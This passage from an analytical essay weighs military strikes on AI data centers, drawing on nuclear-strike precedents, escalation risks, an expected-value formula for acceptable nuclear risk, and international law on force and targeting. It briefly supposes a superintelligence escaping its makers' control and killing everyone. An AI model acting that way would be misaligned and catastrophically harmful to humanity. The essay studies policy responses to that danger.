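| Target's means of retaliation | Very limited | Missiles | Missiles, drones, control of the strait | The same |
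| Fighting already under way | Iraq against Iran | None | Israel against Iran's allies | Little direct fighting since June 2025 |
| Targets | One reactor | One reactor | Nuclear sites, missiles, air defenses | Mainly leaders and armed forces |
| Attack on leaders | None | None | Commanders | Supreme leader and commanders |
| Attacker's public claim | The next day | None for years | Immediate | Immediate |
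| Way to stop | No further demands | Silence and denial | Limited reply, then ceasefire | Competing demands over uranium, the strait and the blockade |
| Result | No reply at the time | No reply | Twelve days of war | Over nine months, unresolved |

Israel announced the Osirak raid the next day, but Iraq lacked the means to respond and did not retaliate, so publicity alone does not explain why some strikes led to wider war and others did not. Iran had missiles and a coast on the Strait of Hormuz in both 2025 and 2026, so these do not explain why the 2026 war was so much longer.

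The attack on Khamenei is a better explanation. Leaders who expect to die in the next strike gain little from restraint, and their successors have a death to avenge. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, November) reported that Iran still wants compensation for the killing, so negotiators have one more thing to settle. Iran had also responded cautiously to the Americans in June 2025 and faced a larger attack eight months later.

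The attackers' aims also changed, from destroying a reactor to forcing a government to give up. An air force can destroy a reactor in one night, but American and Israeli aircraft had not achieved the second aim after nine months. Still, four cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly since both cases that did not lead to wider war involved a single building and no attack on leaders.

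For data centers, this favors a strike on one site with a narrow purpose, the kind the MIRI draft describes. But the purpose could easily grow. If the owner had moved the chips, a coalition searching for them might start to think that the real target was the government protecting them.

### Strikes that governments decided against

The raids that never happened are also evidence, since governments often drew back because they feared the war that might follow.

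In 1963 President Kennedy seriously considered using force to keep China from getting the bomb. The options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons, according to Fuhrmann. Kennedy's envoy raised the idea with the Soviet Union, which was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks.

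China already had nuclear weapons when its troops fought Soviet troops over an island on their border in March 1969. A Soviet diplomat later asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, and the American response was cool. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, and China began border talks the same month. The threat may well have helped bring about the talks, but China kept its weapons.

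In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's plutonium plants at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defense secretary, later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". Military planners expected such a war to kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. North Korea could inflict losses on this scale without a nuclear weapon because its artillery could reach Seoul. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and a deal that autumn froze the program for some years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

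In the 1980s, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war would have been possible, perhaps likely, if she had gone ahead.

China, Pakistan and North Korea all became nuclear powers, and none has used its weapons in war. Restraint has so far done less harm than the advocates of force feared. Yudkowsky would answer that a superintelligence is different because nobody could deter it once it existed. If he is right, this record is a poor guide to the danger of waiting, but it is still useful evidence of how governments behave when a strike could start a large war.

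### When states attack

Relying on individual cases could give too much weight to governments that were afraid. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) therefore compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically what made such cases more likely.

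Governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear program if the two countries had fought before, the target was highly autocratic, or their foreign policies were far apart. Each condition gives a government more reason to fear what the other would do with a bomb. Surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred governments.

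Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for earlier violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Other researchers later got the same numbers by rerunning the analysis with the original data and code. That rules out a calculation error but does not test whether the list of cases is right.

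The finding about retaliation is compatible with the decisions of 1964 and 1994 because it describes a general tendency. The statistics also include attacks that governments only considered, so they are better evidence of what leads a government to plan a strike than of what stops it from carrying one out. Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back against China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe. The study also leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons, so it cannot show that the threat of nuclear retaliation fails to deter strikes.

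Two of the study's conditions fit data centers badly. A history of violent conflict is "typically necessary" for an attack, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, but a coalition might have to strike a country that none of its members had fought. Fuhrmann also found no strikes on democracies without nuclear weapons, although several democracies considered building them. Governments enforcing an AI agreement would need to fear a forbidden model in a friendly democracy as much as they have feared nuclear weapons in the hands of old enemies.

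### Weak states, allies and nuclear powers

A strike on a single data center in a weak, isolated country would most resemble the Osirak strike. The host could do little to the attacker's homeland, and a limited strike would probably not start a large war. But a militarily weak country can still do serious harm. Iran lost most of its navy and still disrupted the world's oil trade with drones, missiles and mines. An attacker would have to consider what the host could attack, such as shipping lanes, pipelines and foreign bases.

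A country would be very unlikely to strike a data center in an allied country. Fuhrmann calls it "unthinkable" that the United States would have attacked British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. The United States also has better ways to pressure an ally, including cutting off its supply of American chips.

Attacking a rival's ally would be more dangerous, because the rival might come to its defense. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Qatar, which hosts a major American base. No war followed, but within weeks Trump signed an order promising to treat any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. A raid on a data center in a country with no such promise could lead a nuclear power to make one, and another strike there would then risk war with that power.

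Attacking a nuclear power carries the greatest danger, as Stokes acknowledged when he discussed bombing China. The attacker would need to hit several dozen sites and probably radars and command centers, some of which may also serve the target's nuclear forces. Its leaders would have minutes to judge whether the incoming missiles carried nuclear warheads and whether the attacker meant to destroy their ability to retaliate. If they feared losing their nuclear weapons, they would have a reason to use them first.

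Ukraine's strikes inside Russia are the main evidence that this danger can be exaggerated. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, yet its drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry them in June 2025, and it hit data centers belonging to Yandex, VK and Sberbank in October 2026. Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack, which shows that a nuclear power can lose valuable data centers, and even part of its nuclear force, without using its remaining weapons.

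But Russia and Ukraine had been at war since 2022, so the strikes on data centers could not start a war between them. Russia could respond with the conventional missiles it was already firing, and it continued to destroy Ukrainian data centers that month. It also had no reason to fear that Ukraine was about to disarm it. None of these limits on escalation would apply to an American attack on China. Yandex also trails the leading AI developers by years, so Russia's leaders had no reason to think that their country's future depended on its supercomputers, but China's leaders might think so about their own.

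### Whether some risk of nuclear war is acceptable

Yudkowsky argued that governments should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. Successive American governments have already accepted some risk of nuclear war by promising to defend NATO allies, in order to deter an attack. The important question is how large a risk would be worth taking.

Let d be the chance that the forbidden project would cause human extinction if nobody attacked it. This includes the chance that the intelligence about it is right. Let s be the chance that a strike would prevent that outcome for good, and q the chance that the strike would cause a nuclear war. Finally, let A be the harm of extinction and N the harm of the nuclear war. Leaving other costs aside, the strike does more good than harm if:

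q < d × s × (A/N)

If a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and only people alive today count, A/N is 2. Counting future generations as well would make the ratio much larger, because survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild and nobody could rebuild after extinction. The last two columns give the highest acceptable chance of nuclear war for ratios of 2 and 100.

| Chance that the project causes extinction (d) | Chance that a strike prevents it (s) | Limit if A/N = 2 | Limit if A/N = 100 |
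|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 90% | Any risk |
| 90% | 5% | 9% | Any risk |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | Any risk |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |

With the lower ratio, the acceptable risk ranges from 0.1% to 90%, a factor of 900. Most of that range comes from d, about which people disagree enormously. Yudkowsky's view of AI is close to the top row, and given his estimate of d, accepting some nuclear risk is reasonable if a strike has a fair chance of working.

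The higher ratio makes the result depend on a moral judgment that many people reject. It would justify risking a 5% chance of nuclear war to try to stop a project with a 1% chance of causing extinction, even if the strike would probably fail. I would be wary of any policy that looks attractive only at this ratio, since a small error in d or s would then send a government into a nuclear crisis needlessly.

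The weakest part of Yudkowsky's case is the length of the delay. Strikes would probably delay a superpower for far less time than he thought safety research needed, and they would have to be repeated to keep the delay from shrinking. If each strike had a 2% chance of causing nuclear war, the combined chance over twelve strikes would be about 22%.

Against a small country that could not replace its chips, s would be much higher and q close to zero. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works best for targets with little nuclear risk. The formula also omits conventional war, which is much more likely than nuclear war. No one has used a nuclear weapon in the 2026 war with Iran, but Trump has put its cost to American taxpayers alone at $47 billion or more.

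### An ultimatum to a nuclear power

One critic of Yudkowsky's article asked how the United States would respond if China threatened air strikes on its data centers unless it dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The critic put the chance of the United States complying below 1%, arguing that American leaders would suspect a bluff and that giving in would invite further demands from China and others. The critic thought they would be more likely to speed up AI research, neglect safety and hide their data centers.

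When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war. On this argument, the threat makes nuclear war more likely without making AI safer. It might even make AI more dangerous, in which case s would be negative and no nuclear risk would be worth taking.

Yudkowsky proposed enforcing an agreement whose members all accept the same limits. A government that complied would arguably have less reason to fear new demands than one facing a rival's ultimatum. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that a nuclear power can give way when its rival also accepts limits. Kennedy considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba but chose a naval blockade, and reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

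Those missiles were outside Soviet territory, though, and giving them up left the Soviet Union's own arsenal intact. Closing data centers at home would be a much larger concession. A nuclear power that had refused to join the agreement might also see little difference between a demand from a coalition and one from its main rival.

Another strong point from the critic is that if most governments feared AI enough to risk nuclear war over it, they would also be willing to spend vast sums on safety research and cut a defiant country off from chips and trade. These measures would reduce the danger without bombing anyone, leaving less for a strike to prevent. Supporters of strikes can reply that a determined government might hold out anyway. But the country best able to do without foreign chips and trade is probably China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

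## What international law says about such strikes

To be lawful, a strike must comply with two separate bodies of law. One governs whether a state may use force at all, so an unprovoked attack on an air base is illegal even if every bomb hits a military aircraft. The other, the law of armed conflict, governs how a state fights and binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A country defending itself against invasion still breaks this law if it deliberately bombs a working hospital.

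### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against the territory or political independence of another state. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains the two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force under Article 42, and a state can defend itself against an armed attack under Article 51 if its response is necessary and proportionate. A state that claims self-defense has to justify itself to the Council.

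Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before it is attacked. They often cite a dispute from 1837, when British forces destroyed the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Middle East Eye says the modern test requires clear evidence that the other side intends to attack and only a short time left to stop it.

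Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia read imminence more broadly and would allow a state to act in its "last window of opportunity", even if the expected attack is some way off. This reading best supports a strike on a data center, because a later strike may be useless once the owner has copied the weights. But the state must still have good reason to expect an attack, and the country that hosts the data center may not be planning one.

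Yudkowsky mainly fears an accident in which a superintelligence kills everyone against its makers' wishes. International law has a separate plea, called necessity, for dangers without an attacker. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. However, the UN's International Law Commission, which set out the plea in 2001, excluded breaches of the most fundamental rules, including the ban on aggression. Some lawyers think minor uses of force might still qualify, but bombing a large data center would be hard to describe as minor.

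A state may also use force in self-defense only against whoever attacked it. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) applies this rule to Iran's strikes on civilian facilities in Gulf states that had not attacked it, and finds the strikes indefensible. If a private company were training the forbidden model, the attacker would have to justify bombing the country that hosted the company's data center.

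Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also covers threats of force. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. The open warning that the commentary on MIRI's draft treaty recommends as a deterrent could therefore break the Charter even if no strike followed.

### How other governments reacted

Two law professors, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, surveyed reactions to the 2026 attack on Iran in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). They found much more disagreement among governments than among lawyers.

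| Strike | Attacker's legal claim | Reactions of other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Self-defense | Unanimous condemnation by the Security Council |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | None in public | Few protests |
| Iran, June 2025 | Self-defense, as part of a continuing conflict | G7 support for Israel's right to defend itself; condemnation by China, Russia and many Muslim countries |
| Iran, February 2026 | Self-defense, as part of a continuing conflict | Support from Canada, Australia and Ukraine; no legal verdict from Germany or Japan; rejection by Spain and Italy; condemnation by China and Russia, and of both sides by the African Union |

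On 19 June 1981, the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0, with the United States in favor, to condemn Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the Council called the raid a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards. It stressed that Iraq had joined the NPT and satisfied the inspectors, whereas Israel had not joined. The Council called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the agency and said Iraq deserved redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

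The emphasis on inspection suggests that a coalition would face the strongest protests if it bombed a data center that inspectors were already visiting. The weak reaction to the 2007 raid on Syria's secret reactor fits this pattern, but it is limited evidence about the law because Israel offered no legal argument for other governments to accept or reject, and Syria denied that there had been a reactor.

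Israel argued in June 2025 that its strikes on Iran were lawful, and most international lawyers who responded disagreed. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that no attack on Israel by Iran or its allies was under way or imminent. Shany and Cohen also thought the strikes failed the test of imminence, but considered them part of a lawful response to a war that Iran's armed allies had been waging against Israel since October 2023.

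They find this argument weaker for 2026. Ceasefires had ended most of the fighting, and the 2025 strikes had set back the nuclear program, so the danger was less urgent. The American justifications also shifted. The US ambassador to the UN cited 47 years of Iranian hostility, and Trump said Iran had been about to attack first, but the White House's report to Congress did not mention an imminent attack.

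### Whether the rule has changed

Customary international law can change when states act differently and come to consider the new conduct lawful. Shany and Cohen think the mild reactions in 2026 may reflect a growing belief that the current rules do not work. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the attack under international law would have "relatively little effect".

Two ideas could replace the strict rule, though both have drawn reservations. The first is that a use of force can be "illegal but legitimate", a phrase associated with NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. The second is a right of self-preservation, under which the law could not require a state to wait to be destroyed. Israel's supporters make this argument about an Iranian bomb, and a government that shared Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence could make it about a data center.

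Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to Shany and Cohen, argues that the United States and Israel simply broke the law. A government trying to change a rule would propose a new one that other countries could also use. Neither government did so, and neither asked the Security Council or the General Assembly for approval. Most of the UN's 193 members cannot send their militaries far beyond their borders, so they have good reason to keep the ban on using force.

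The reply is more convincing on the law. The ICJ held in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception to it, as both attackers did by claiming self-defense. Merz declined to judge the attack, but he did not say that every country may do the same. Shany and Cohen are right about the politics, though. No attacker in these four cases faced UN sanctions, and a powerful coalition that bombed a data center could probably avoid them too.

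The coalition's rivals could also invoke a right of self-preservation. If the United States had invoked it first, it would be in a weak position to object when China did the same.

### What a treaty could add

A government can agree to the use of force on its territory, for example by inviting foreign troops to help fight rebels. It is less clear whether a treaty can give that consent years in advance. The nearest precedent is Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding act, which lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* notes that many states support the idea but that it has not developed in practice.

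The MIRI draft would go further than the African Union's rule, which requires the Union's assembly of leaders to decide on an intervention. Under the draft, any member of the AI coalition could strike before the council had voted. A government accused of building a forbidden model would probably announce that it no longer consented to strikes. Some lawyers would say its consent ended immediately, and others that the treaty's one-year notice period still bound it. An attacker would have a stronger legal case if the treaty stated clearly that consent lasted through that year, but the UN Charter would still prevail if the treaty conflicted with it.

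A treaty creates no obligations for a country that has not accepted it, so the agreement would not affect a non-member's rights under the UN Charter. The agreement also could not widen the right of self-defense in Article 51, on which Scher and colleagues rely, against a non-member.

If nearly every country joined the treaty and its ban became binding customary law, training a forbidden model would be illegal even for many countries that hadn't joined. But breaking a rule does not by itself make it lawful to attack a country. Syria breached its safeguards obligations by hiding its reactor, and the lawful penalties were diplomatic and economic. A treaty would be more useful for organizing penalties like these, such as the sanctions in the MIRI draft, than for justifying strikes.

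Unlike the treaty's members, the Security Council could limit AI training even in countries that had not joined the treaty, and could authorize force against any that defied the limits. Almost every country has agreed under the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can act on a threat to peace before anyone has attacked. In 2004 it required all states, including those outside the relevant treaties, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups.

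Security Council authorization would take nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Each of the five could therefore block a strike on itself or a friendly country. This closes the clearest legal route to a strike on the United States or China, which have most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend action under the Uniting for Peace procedure. According to the reply to Shany and Cohen, this could plausibly support the use of force, but lawyers disagree.

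### When a data center is a lawful target

Once fighting starts, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, explains that an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A data center has no military character of its own, so its status depends on how the enemy's forces use it or intend to use it.

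Schmitt and Klaudia Klonowska applied this test in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (Just Security, March 2026). A data center would qualify if it stored military intelligence, supported operational planning or ran military AI. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon would not be enough, because the particular building has to serve the military. A building where a model now used by the military was trained would not qualify on that basis if the model runs elsewhere, because bombing it would give the attacker no advantage that the law recognizes.

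Iranian state television said the March attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting Iran's enemies. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker must establish that role before it strikes. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. There is no public evidence that any military was using the three Amazon sites. The Pentagon generally requires its cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, and Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* (2026) notes that Amazon's top-secret service appears to be physically separate from its commercial one.

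An attacker must judge each building separately, so Iran's list of 18 companies could not make all their offices and data centers lawful targets. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* criticizes Ukraine's campaign against the Russian retailer Wildberries on this ground, arguing that Ukraine targeted the company as a whole. By the same rule, Ukraine would need evidence of military use for each of the three Yandex sites it hit.

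Zelensky's talk of a mirror-like response is not a legal justification, because Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian objects. For the same reason, Russia could not justify an attack on a Kyiv data center by citing what Ukraine had done to Yandex.

Governments also disagree about whether an attacker may target the enemy's sources of money. The United States holds that an attacker may destroy things that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it. Schmitt and most states reject this view because it could make almost any profitable business a target. If other states adopted it, American AI companies would be at considerable risk because they earn and spend so much.

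### Hospitals, banks and backups

A data center that serves an army in one room and a hospital in another can still be a military objective. The attacker must weigh the civilian harm it expects against the military advantage, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as military, so they don't count damage to the civilian servers inside as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross and many others would.

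Both sides accept that an attacker must consider foreseeable harm beyond the building. This includes the deaths of patients because a hospital lost its records, but not customers' trouble reaching their bank accounts, unless that leads to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of civilian data counts as damage to an object. Harm beyond the building is especially hard to predict for data centers because owners seldom disclose which services run where.

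Backups make a strike harder to justify legally. Klonowska and Schmitt note that if an army keeps the same data at several sites, destroying one of them brings little advantage. The same would be true of a model's weights. If the owner had copied them elsewhere, a strike on one site would gain less, so less civilian harm would be enough to make it unlawful.

The attacker must also take all feasible precautions. It has to check what the building is used for and consider whether a cyberattack or a smaller strike would achieve the same result with less harm. Attacking at night may spare workers. The law also calls for warning civilians when circumstances permit, but a warning would let the owner save the model's weights, so a coalition would probably argue that it could not give one. The engineers inside are normally civilians, who are protected from attack. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament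 research institute (UNIDIR), discusses whether staff could lose that protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Training a commercial model would hardly count as direct participation.

### What the defender owes its civilians

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I also requires a country that may be attacked to protect civilians from the effects of attacks as far as feasible. McKenzie and Massingham apply this duty to the design of digital infrastructure. In *Data Centers at War* (2026), Klonowska and Schmitt stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war.

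According to their March article, a government can keep military work out of commercial data centers altogether, as South Korea did by building a separate center for defense data. When North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. A government that needs a commercial provider can ask for separate buildings or modules. If that is impossible, it can at least keep military systems away from health and banking records.

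Using the same servers for different kinds of work, as Yandex does, is efficient but would be a poor choice for military work. A government that put hospital records in a military data center to discourage an attack would be violating its own legal duty, but the attacker would still have to take harm to the patients into account.

### A civilian laboratory in peacetime

The attacks of 2026 took place during wars, where an attacker could at least claim that a data center was helping the enemy's forces. A coalition that bombed a civilian AI laboratory in a country at peace could not cite an existing war. Its first bomb would start a war in the legal sense, and the rules on targets would apply from that moment.

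Under Schmitt's account of the law, an attacker may act on an object's intended future use, but it needs reliable evidence that the enemy will use the object for military purposes. The mere possibility of conversion is not enough. The coalition could argue that a superintelligence would be a weapon of unmatched power and that any government would seize it, but this argument would not meet that standard. Reliable evidence might be available for a laboratory run by the Chinese army, and so for some versions of the case Stokes wants the United States to study. The legal case for striking a commercial developer with no military customers would be much weaker.

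A strike to prevent the accident that Yudkowsky fears would be the hardest to justify under this test. It could save everyone, including the people of the host country, but the test is whether it would weaken an enemy's armed forces. Security Council approval would not by itself solve this problem, because it would authorize the coalition to use force but would not make a civilian laboratory a military objective.
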